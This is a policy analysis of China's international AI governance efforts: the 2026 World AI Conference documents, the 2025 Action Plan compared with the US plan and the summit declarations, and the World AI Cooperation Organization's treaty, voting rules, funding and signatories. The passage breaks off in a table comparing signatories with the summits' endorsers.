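China released four policy documents on the first day of the 2026 conference. The table's description of the Chair's Statement is based on its full text. The descriptions of the other three are based on Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) and CADE Project's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026).

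| Document | Who issued it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's Statement | The chair of the conference | Fifteen points, including innovation, open source, energy, jobs, security, the UN, trade and standards |
| AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan | The NDRC and other Chinese government departments | Data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, standards, safety and AI for the common good |
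| International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan | No issuer named; released under the joint guidance of China's industry ministry and unnamed "relevant parties" | Ethics throughout an AI system's life, risk controls by category and level, and help for developing countries |
| Initiative on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) | China's cyberspace regulator and other organisations | Common ways for agents to identify themselves, connect and communicate across companies and borders, with safeguards |

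The Chair's Statement is the conference's closest equivalent to a summit declaration. Xinhua published the full Chinese text, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), at 13:44 on 17 July, hours after Xi's speech and three days before the conference closed. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published an English version, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), twelve minutes later. It already described the four-day event in the past tense.

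The Shanghai statement does not list its endorsers. It sets out what "the Conference" noted and called for, then switches to "we" without explaining who that includes. At Bletchley, Britain published a chair's summary, but the participating governments also issued a declaration in their own names. The missing list matters more than the Shanghai statement's early publication, which proves little because governments usually settle such texts in advance. Britain also released the Bletchley Declaration on its summit's first day.

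China can host a meeting that produces a collective text. On 24 July it held a forum on AI in Chengdu for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group, which includes the United States. The statement was issued in the name of APEC's "member economies" (APEC, 2026). The Shanghai conference has no members in whose name it could issue a statement, and with a chair's text China does not have to find wording that some 80 delegations could accept. A chair's text also lets governments attend without committing themselves to anything, so attendance is even weaker evidence of support than a signature on a summit declaration.

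The ministries' documents differ from the previous year's plan. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) presents that plan as the conference's own publication, and Concordia AI doubted its practical effect partly because no government body was publicly responsible for carrying it out. In 2026 the NDRC put its name to one plan, and the industry ministry committed to advancing another with international organisations. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the NDRC's plan "unmistakably" a to-do list for WAICO, although the plan does not name WAICO.

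Xi's own offers were more specific. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional and political groups, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS. Divided among more than a hundred developing countries, the training would come to fewer than ten places each a year, enough to train some officials and engineers but not to build a national AI workforce. Still, the offer has a number, a deadline and a provider, so other governments will be able to check whether China delivers.

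### Which of the summits' jobs does it do?

The conference already does much of what the New Delhi summit does. Both bring political leaders, companies and researchers together under an agenda set by the host. The Chair's Statement and New Delhi's declaration both cover skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. China can also follow up through its own ministries, whereas the New Delhi endorsers only took note of most of the summit's products.

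The overlap with Bletchley and Seoul is smaller. Shanghai has a domestic version of the safety promises that developers made at Seoul. Organisers of a 2025 session released updated voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies in China had signed. In the 2026 Chair's Statement, China also asks the world's leading AI companies to add guardrails to their models. But without the American laboratories, the conference cannot obtain promises from several of the companies that matter most. It also does not produce its own scientific assessment, and the statement instead supports the UN's scientific panel.

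China uses the conference for some purposes that the summits do not serve. It sells Chinese technology there, and the Chair's Statement proposes considering international trade rules for AI. China also used the conference to found WAICO, a new organisation that 29 countries signed up to. A day after they signed up, China expressed concern in the statement about the fragmentation of AI governance.

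Two forums that do the same job are rivals only if governments have to choose between them. The Chair's Statement does not mention the AI summits or discourage anyone from attending them, and a country can accept training places from China and still endorse a summit declaration. Scheduling may be a tighter constraint. In 2027 the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York in May and the next AI summit meets in Geneva in June, about a month before the Shanghai conference's usual dates. Small foreign ministries may not be able to send senior people to all three.

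## What does the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan ask for?

Whether governments have to choose between Shanghai and the summits depends partly on what each asks of them. Before 2026, China's fullest account of what it asks was the 2025 Action Plan, which the organisers of the World AI Conference published on the day WAICO was proposed. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about spreading AI, and they hardly conflict with the summits' declarations. The plan conflicts more with American policy, especially over who writes technical standards.

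### Thirteen points, one of them about risk

The largest group of points in the Action Plan concerns adoption and infrastructure. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for faster construction of data centres, clean power and networks, and for the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farms. It also asks public bodies to lead by using reliable AI in their own services and regularly assessing its safety.

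The plan asks developers in different countries to share code and technical documentation, under safety guidelines for open-source communities. It limits this open flow to "non-sensitive technology resources", so a government can still hold back whatever it considers sensitive. The plan also calls for a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", perhaps through a global platform. Iria Puyosa, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, warns that Chinese calls for secure data flows often reflect a wish to keep data under state control.

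The Action Plan proposes common efficiency standards for electricity and water use and calls for low-power chips. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. Its other points cover technical standards, safety, the UN's Global Digital Compact and the participation of companies and researchers.

By this count, eight of the thirteen points are mainly about developing or using AI, and only point 10 is wholly about risk. The energy point deals with a side effect of AI's growth, and the remaining three deal with how governance should work. The count slightly understates the plan's attention to safety, because several of the development points have a safety clause. For example, the capacity-building point includes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

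The plan is milder than the 2023 Initiative. It drops the Initiative's complaints about exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures, and the closest it comes to them is a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* points out that the text does not name the United States or any other country.

### Standards, testing and the "main channel"

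Point 8 concerns technical standards, which are agreed specifications such as a common method for testing a model. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory, and then the companies that helped draft them have a head start. The Action Plan supports a role for the ITU and for two bodies made up of national standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also asks industry to write standards on security and ethics faster.

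All three bodies are much older than the AI summits, and Western countries are active in them. So point 8 does not set up a Chinese alternative, though China uses them energetically. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) reports that the ITU has released standards led by a Chinese government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), on subjects including code generation and platforms for large AI models.

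Point 10 is closest to the work of the Bletchley summit. It calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, controls that vary with the type and level of risk, and more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. It also asks governments to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Concordia AI sees strong support here for international safety measures, including a global framework for sharing threat information. But the plan does not define a threat or specify which incidents a government should report, to whom and how quickly.

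Some work on these subjects has followed, though it is still mostly at the planning stage. According to Yao, ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote an AI safety network for safety assessment, early warning and emergency coordination. Tanner and colleagues report that, at an ITU summit in July 2026, CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing large models.

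In point 11, the Global AI Governance Action Plan asks governments to carry out the Global Digital Compact and treat the UN as the "main channel", wording that left room for other channels such as WAICO. It also backs the "early operation" of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, both of which the General Assembly set up a month later.

The same point calls for a "multilateral" system of digital governance, which in UN debates usually means that states decide. But point 13 calls for a "multi-stakeholder" model. The Atlantic Council's Graham Brookie believes that China ultimately wants to replace multi-stakeholder governance with state control. The text neither confirms nor refutes this. Point 13 offers companies and researchers dialogue and exchanges but no say in decisions. Social organisations and individual citizens appear only in point 1.

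### Who is supposed to do all this?

Most of the plan's requests begin "We need to", and "we" could mean the conference, China or every government. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article on the website of the state newspaper China Daily, calls the plan "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the published text lists no partners.

The plan addresses a few of its requests to specific groups. It asks public bodies to adopt AI, standards organisations to talk to each other more, and the leading AI countries, which plainly include the United States as well as China, to help the rest. It does not name anyone to carry out any part of point 10.

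The plan also lacks deadlines, funding and any means of enforcement. The only year in its thirteen points is in the name of the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Governments do not have to report their progress, and no organization checks it.

Points 4 to 6, which cover subjects including computing power, open source and data, gained some official backing a year later. The NDRC's 2026 plan also covers those three subjects, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

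### The plan beside the Paris and New Delhi texts

The governments that signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 had already agreed to much of what the Shanghai plan contains. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists all three among the 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration.

| Subject | 2025 Action Plan | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
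|---|---|---|---|
| Help for developing countries | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets | Capacity building and a platform for public-interest AI | Affordable access; a voluntary charter on spreading AI |
| Open source | Cross-border communities, with safety guidelines | Support for open models | Support "where appropriate" |
| Energy | Common standards for energy and water efficiency | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency | Voluntary principles on efficiency and resilience |
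| Jobs | Public AI skills, but nothing on employment | Observatories on AI and work | Voluntary principles on reskilling |
| Human rights | "Rights and interests" of women and children | AI based on human rights | Absent |
| Technical standards | The ITU, ISO and IEC | A general reference | Absent |
| Risk | Testing, threat information, emergency response | Praise for the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
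| United Nations | "Main channel"; support for the panel and Dialogue | Support for the panel and Dialogue | Absent |
| The other side's forum | No mention of the summits | Names the 2025 World AI Conference | No mention of the conference |

A government could easily follow all three texts, which overlap most on access, open source and energy. The Chinese plan is more specific about risk than the New Delhi declaration, which recognises the importance of security and points to industry's voluntary measures. But the declaration has a list of named governments supporting it, which the Chinese plan lacks.

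China and the summits also both supported the UN in 2025, since the Paris signatories had endorsed the same two UN bodies five months earlier. They differed only when the New Delhi declaration left the UN out. The United States had rejected the Paris statement but accepted this one, so the UN may have been left out partly to win US support, though the declaration doesn't explain the omission.

As the last row of the table shows, the Paris signatories named the 2025 World AI Conference among the coming events where they could follow up their commitments, but the plan published at that conference mentions neither Paris nor any other AI summit. China could easily have presented its plan as follow-up to the Paris statement, which it had signed. The omission is weak evidence of rivalry, though, because the New Delhi declaration does not mention the Shanghai conference or the earlier summits either,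 and nobody thinks India is competing with its own summit series.

### The American plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three days before the Chinese plan. It begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Much of it concerns domestic policy, such as cutting regulation and building data centres, but the last of its three parts covers diplomacy and security.

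One heading in that part of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The text under it lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and others as sources of proposals on AI. The administration complains that too many of these efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or are influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

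Both plans mention the ITU, China's as a proper place to write standards and the American one as a place to resist China. The American list does not include the AI summits. The two documents suggest that both governments expected to compete in the standards bodies and the UN, and gave the summits little thought.

China and the United States also expected to compete for customers. In its plan, the United States promises to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards together to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council argues that China is better at combining technology with diplomacy because it has spent years building coalitions of developing countries in UN bodies. She doubts that the United States can counter this while it cuts the State Department staff who know those bodies. But the United States has found partners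 elsewhere, and in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth at a meeting in Washington, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The Chinese and American plans have more in common than their tone suggests. Both encourage open-source AI, interpretability research, testing and emergency preparation. Both also call for building infrastructure faster, although according to Just Security, the Chinese plan adds efficiency standards while the American one would loosen environmental rules. The American plan names a responsible department for most of its actions, which is easier for one government instructing its own officials than for a plan addressed to the whole world.

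### Do Chinese rules help Chinese companies?

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China stands to gain commercially if other countries govern AI as it does. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Their argument starts from China's domestic rules. Developers must register a model before offering it to the public, and it must reflect "core socialist values". Under a national standard, TC260-003, they must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Chinese companies already meet these requirements, so if another country copied them, they could sell there with little extra work. An American company would have to pay for a special version, accept damage to its reputation for censoring its product, or leave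 the market to its competitors. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it offered censored search from 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

Wong and Fedasiuk describe several ways the rules could spread. In 2025 China filed 505 proposals with the ISO and IEC, many of them related to AI and the internet, and tried to lead work on 285 international standards. It also makes regional agreements, such as with ASEAN. But Wong and Fedasiuk consider infrastructure the most important route. Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese rules simply because they are convenient.

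The commercial reasoning is sound if other governments copy the content rules, but Wong and Fedasiuk do not name one that has adopted China's audits of training data. Their closest examples are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for ASEAN's use. They also acknowledge a debate over whether China's many proposals to standards bodies reflect expertise or an effort to submit as many as possible.

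Basu gives the best reason to doubt that the copying will happen on a large scale. Online content controls have spread to countries as different as Iran, India and Indonesia, but he attributes this mainly to domestic politics. A government that wants to censor chatbots will create trouble for American companies with or without a Chinese standard. He also thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's approach wholesale, since many see value in human rights safeguards and want to deal with several powers. His remark that developing countries had not backed China's new institution is out of date, because governments signed WAICO's founding agreement two months after he wrote, but joining an organisation is very different from adopting a censorship standard.

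The text of the 2025 Action Plan gives Wong and Fedasiuk's argument little support. They write that China's international language about sovereignty, algorithmic bias and "high-quality" data echoes its domestic regulation. Yet the United States endorsed respect for sovereignty in New Delhi, and Western governments also worry about biased algorithms. Wong and Fedasiuk also write that the plan's laboratories, safety assessments and datasets "risk excluding American competitors by design". But Point 12 invites every leading AI country to take part in this work, so any exclusion would have to come from how China runs the projects.

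Yao responds to the charge by arguing that aid should not depend on a country adopting a particular regulatory system, and that no project should require partners to cut ties with other countries' technology. This is advice from a Shanghai research centre, not evidence of what China does. It also doesn't answer the argument about convenience, because a ministry can end up adopting Chinese rules even if nobody makes them a condition of aid.

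Wong and Fedasiuk's claims about the models themselves are better supported. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the army's crushing of the Tiananmen protests on 4 June 1989, and some of the political slant remains even in downloaded copies without the basic filters. Chinese models are spreading fast. Yao reports that Alibaba's Qwen series had passed a billion downloads on the Hugging Face platform by February 2026. Developers can use these models without any government adopting a Chinese rule. Their spread increases competition for American companies and extends the reach of Chinese political limits, but it creates no legal barrier to American products.

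Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in multilateral work on AI governance instead of dismissing it, and to look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. Britain and India have hosted AI summits, but Wong and Fedasiuk do not suggest using the summit series for this purpose.

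## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement create?

The 2025 Action Plan put nobody in charge of carrying it out. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day the plan came out, and a year later it became the only one of China's four forums based on a treaty. Its founding agreement provides for members, a council, a secretariat and several sources of funding. The agreement gives WAICO hardly any power over governments or companies, so its influence will depend on which countries ratify the agreement, who funds the organisation and who staffs its Shanghai office.

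### From a speech to a treaty

Li made the proposal on 26 July 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". China was already considering Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

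Xi Jinping repeated the proposal on 1 November at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, the first time he had put it to other leaders at a multilateral summit. He hoped the organisation would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. The treaty that governments signed eight and a half months later lists the same three subjects together in the same order. Although China had invited other countries to help design the organisation, the treaty kept China's outline on at least this point.

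The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, almost a year after Li's speech. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, and that the UN Secretary-General attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Two sent a minister, and diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry put the total at 38 countries.

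The ministry calls all 38 "founding members", but signing a treaty of this kind does not normally bind a country to it. A signatory has approved the text and becomes a party only by ratifying it or giving equivalent consent. Parties must meet their obligations once the treaty is in force.

China says it was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. At the same meeting it adopted laws on corruption and Antarctica and a revised water law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that AI governance could not wait and that China had responded as fast as it could, in less than four months. The speed suggests that the treaty was a priority, though ratification itself was hardly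 in doubt, since China had proposed the organisation and will host it.

Russia followed within two weeks, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, the Russian state news site Vesti reported on 18 November. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so if Russia's acceptance counts as one, only one more country needs to ratify it.

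### What WAICO is for

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the agreement's main articles in August 2026. Article 2 sets out four purposes:

- to develop and apply human-centred AI that is available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development;
- to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
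- to address AI's risks collectively, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Only the last of the four purposes is about risk, a share roughly similar to that in the 2025 Action Plan. The second is the closest to the Initiative's complaints about export controls. The wording is mild enough for almost any government to accept, but China could later cite the word "non-discriminatory" to object to American restrictions on chips.

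Article 3 lists WAICO's functions, the most concrete of which is a platform to match supply and demand among member states. For example, a health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays might post a request, and another member might offer a product. This is closer to the work of a trade promotion agency than to that of a regulator. China has a great deal to supply, so Chinese companies would probably win much of the business.

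WAICO is also meant to help countries build capacity, encourage joint research and open-source development, work with other international organisations, and promote "convergence" with UN processes. Another function is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Shared standards could give companies that already meet them an early commercial advantage across member countries.

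Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so members will have to discuss military uses elsewhere. The limit applies to the organisation's own work and does not restrict members' armed forces. The limit may be hard to apply in some cases, since a model that finds flooded villages in satellite images can also be trained to find tanks.

### The Council and the Secretariat

WAICO has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council, which takes the decisions. At its yearly plenary session, the Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which would make it awkward for China to hold the post year after year. The agreement does not specify the chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to do so in its rules of procedure.

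The agreement does not set up a smaller board to supervise the staff between plenary sessions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has such a board, made up of 35 countries, which meets several times a year. The WAICO Council has the power to create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up something similar. Until it does, the Secretariat may work with fairly little supervision for most of the year.

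### The voting rule in numbers

Under Article 7, the Council first seeks consensus and votes only if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted". A proposal then passes if two-thirds of the members "present and voting" support it. Any Council decision also requires a quorum of two-thirds of all members.

Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so an organisation of 29 members needs 20 present. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so 14 votes pass the proposal. The table gives the results for three members, for the original 29 signatories and for the 38 of November 2026, assuming every member present votes.

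| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only the quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Slightly less than half the members can therefore take a decision when attendance is poor (14 of 29 countries, or 18 of 38). As membership grows, the minimum share approaches two-thirds of a two-thirds quorum, or 44%. When everyone attends, a proposal needs much broader support. Thirteen of 38 members could block it by voting against it, or prevent any decision by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be one short of the quorum.

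Magliveras gives lower figures. He writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and one vote with three. But 13 out of 20 is 65%, just under two-thirds, and one out of two is half. He seems to have rounded down where the rule requires rounding up.

Both of his figures are possible if a member abstains. The UN General Assembly does not count a country that abstains as "voting". If the WAICO Council adopts the same practice and one of the 20 members present abstains, two-thirds of the remaining 19 votes is 12.67, so 13 votes are enough. If one of two members abstains, the other can pass the proposal alone. But 13 is then not the minimum with 20 members present, because seven votes would be enough if ten members abstained.

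Magliveras's underlying concern still holds after the correction. With three parties, two can meet without the third, or outvote it if it attends. He says this would turn WAICO into a "bilateral arrangement" and defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation. Two states could settle matters that later members would have to accept, such as the rules of procedure, the scale of contributions and the admission of new members, though no single state could force a decision through against opposition.

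The first parties have a good reason not to settle the important questions before other signatories ratify. A signatory that found those questions already decided might not ratify, and China clearly wants a large organisation. China could avoid this problem by waiting for more ratifications before the Council takes up anything important. Whether it waits will be an early sign of how much say it intends to give the others.

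China has no veto under the rules Magliveras describes. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, China would need the votes of 12 other members to block a proposal and 25 to pass one.

### Who pays

WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions. The Council is to set them according to each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay.

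Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose a postal model. One likely reason is that nearly every country already belongs to the UPU and has a class there, so the Council does not have to rank its members from scratch.

WAICO's other sources of income also resemble the UPU's. Besides their regular contributions, UPU members pay affiliated cooperatives for services, and the union collects fees and voluntary contributions. WAICO may keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members, other countries or international organisations. WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and others.

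The Council must approve outside funding, which must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. This would rule out a donation made on condition that WAICO drop its work on safety. It would be less useful against a gift that fits WAICO's purposes and also benefits the giver. For example, a cloud-computing company could pay for a course that teaches officials to use its platform, which would build capacity, as the agreement intends, but also bring the company customers.

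Magliveras presumes that the "governments" allowed to donate are those of non-members. If the word also covers members, China could finance whole programmes on top of its regular contribution, without any change to the scale. The Council will probably have to settle the question when it adopts its financial regulations. If few countries ratify, WAICO will collect less in contributions and need donors more.

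### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. An applicant does not have to adopt particular AI rules or endorse the Initiative first, though the Council must approve its application. The United States could apply, and on the face of the text its political system would not count against it. These terms are evidence against the idea that China designed WAICO as a closed bloc, but a group of more than a third of the voting members could still keep a country out.

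Only states can join WAICO. The European Union took part in the Bletchley summit in its own right, but it could deal with WAICO only as a separate international organisation. Companies may give money or supply products but do not get a seat on the Council.

Three ratifications is a very low threshold for starting a worldwide organisation. IRENA, the renewable energy agency, needed 25. The low threshold lets China show the remaining signatories a working organisation without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify. But WAICO could start with too few members to pay for much. Magliveras writes that its future would be "in the balance" if the number of parties did not grow substantially.

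He thinks some members might then consider leaving. Article 17 allows members to leave with at least a year's written notice. A departing country still owes whatever it has failed to pay.

### What the organisation cannot do

The functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO are to align, coordinate, promote and share, and none of them would allow it to impose AI rules on its members. The Council can make binding decisions about the organisation itself, such as how much each member pays.

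Magliveras nevertheless considers what would happen if WAICO produced "hard law", meaning rules that legally bind states. He suggests, without predicting it, that WAICO could do so through binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. This is difficult to reconcile with the functions he describes. International organisations generally have only the powers their members gave them, expressly or by implication, and a mandate to "build policy consensus" is a weak basis for binding a country that voted no. Members could still agree to be bound, most obviously by signing a further treaty.

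WAICO also has no inspectors. The IAEA, which some proposals take as a model for AI, can inspect nuclear sites to check that a country is keeping its promises. WAICO's functions under Article 3 do not include inspecting data centres, testing a company's model without its consent or requiring accident reports. The Council could ask members to volunteer such information.

Magliveras does not describe any penalties either. A member that ignored a standard it had helped to write would probably face only criticism from the other members.

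The 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, legally requires the countries that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. Magliveras writes that nobody had ratified it, but the Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU did so on 15 May 2026. A government joining the convention may have to change its laws, whereas one joining WAICO mainly has to pay its contribution.

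For the same reason, an EU country could join WAICO without changing any of the EU's mandatory rules. Magliveras cites those rules, above all the AI Act of 2024, to explain why the EU would stay out, but distrust of China is a likelier obstacle.

WAICO's lack of powers also means its agreement hardly conflicts with the AI summits' declarations. A country could pay its WAICO contribution, adopt some of the shared standards and still endorse every summit text issued so far.

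### How far could China steer it?

Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China will have one vote among many once the Council meets, but it will have advantages beyond its vote.

The first is the organisation's seat. A host government usually provides the premises, agrees the organisation's legal status and issues visas to foreign staff and delegates. Chinese officials will be able to visit the Secretariat on any working day, while many small countries will have to deal with it from their embassies in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

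Staff may matter more than the building. A new organisation with few parties and little money will probably hire or borrow its first employees from the host's ministries and universities. They would draft the first budget and work programme, and would know the organisation's work better than delegates who come once a year. Magliveras explains how the Council elects its chairperson but not how WAICO chooses the head of the Secretariat, which could easily be the more powerful post.

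China has already begun to describe the programme. On 9 November the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Those aims fit the agreement, but China chose which of its four purposes to emphasise. A Chinese ministry, the NDRC, also issued the July 2026 plan that Trivium China reads as a to-do list for WAICO.

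Under the agreement, other members can resist by blocking proposals, refusing donations, electing a chairperson from another region, or leaving. Signatories that have not ratified can simply wait and see how the organisation behaves. But a government that joined for training places or cheap computing power may not care who writes the agenda, as long as it receives those benefits.

China will therefore probably have most of the influence in the early years, mainly because it will prepare what the others vote on. This could change if several larger members paid substantial contributions and sent their own people to Shanghai. The treaty's text would be weaker evidence of China's influence than the nationality of the first senior staff, China's share of the budget and the number of proposals that other members initiate.

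### WAICO beside a summit

An AI summit and WAICO work very differently, even where they deal with the same subjects.

| | AI summit | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An invitation from the host government | A treaty |
| Participants | Governments, companies and researchers whom the host invites | Member states |
| Agenda | A new host sets it each time | The Council decides, within the treaty's purposes |
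| Decisions | Each government endorses the declaration or declines | Consensus, or failing that a two-thirds vote |
| Work between meetings | Mostly by the officials of the next host | By the Secretariat |
| Money | Mainly the host's budget for the event | Contributions, donations and project income |
| Leaving | A government stops attending | At least a year's written notice |

The main practical difference between WAICO and the summits is follow-up. If a government promises at a summit to train 500 foreign engineers, the next host may have other priorities, and nobody is responsible for checking a year later how many engineers that government has trained. WAICO's Secretariat could keep a list of such promises, press countries that fall behind and report to the Council. The agreement allows this but does not guarantee it, and China might not welcome being pressed itself.

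A WAICO party must pay money every year and cannot withdraw immediately, so ratifying the agreement is stronger evidence of a government's intentions than endorsing the New Delhi declaration. The 38 signatures are not yet such strong evidence, because a signatory owes nothing unless it ratifies.

A summit can change course quickly, as the series has already done under successive hosts. A treaty sets out WAICO's purposes, and its Council would need consensus or a two-thirds majority even to change emphasis within them.

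The summits have also obtained promises from companies that may not work with WAICO. WAICO's Secretariat might be better than the summits at checking whether companies keep promises like those they made at Seoul, but the American laboratories would first have to agree to work with it.

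## Which countries joined the organization, and had they been part of the summits?

WAICO is open to any state, and 38 countries had signed its founding agreement by November 2026. Only four of them are known to have attended the first summit, at Bletchley: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. At least nine had signed the Paris statement. Most of the rest had been left out of the Bletchley summit. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed the WAICO agreement, nor have most developing countries.

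### The signatories by region

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 29 countries had signed the agreement on 16 July, but named only a few of them. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, gives a fuller list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. That list matches the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which counts 10 African and 12 Asian founders. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, and the ministry named them all in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

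| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
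| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 countries. A 38th had signed by 19 August, when *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reported nine additions since the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gave a total of 38 on 9 November but did not list the countries, so it remains unclear which country is the 38th. The unchanged total suggests that signing slowed sharply after the summer.

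SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese science exchange centre that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Recent figures put their share of the world's population lower, at about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

### Who has not signed

The United States, the six other G7 countries and all 27 EU members are absent. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) notes that South Korea, Australia and New Zealand are absent too. Hárs wrote two days after the ceremony, but none of these countries was among the eight that signed later that month.

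The absences among China's usual partners are more surprising. Seven of the ten countries that belonged to BRICS in 2025 have signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not. The Southeast Asian countries that have not signed are Thailand, Singapore, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. Hárs calls Thailand's absence something of a mystery, given its close ties with China. The Thai prime minister even spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference the day after the signing.

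Ten of the founders were African countries, which Hárs considers surprisingly few given China's perceived influence in Africa. Three more African countries have signed since, but about three-quarters have not, including Nigeria and Egypt. In Latin America, Brazil is the only one of the larger economies to have joined.

Dozens of governments probably attended the Shanghai conference without joining the organisation. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted 102 delegations, though that figure includes international organisations. Some governments may have needed more time, as the eight signatures two weeks later suggest.

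### How many had been at the summits?

The table compares the 37 identified signatories with the countries that endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts.

| Summit text | Countries endorsing it | WAICO signatories among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 4: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya |
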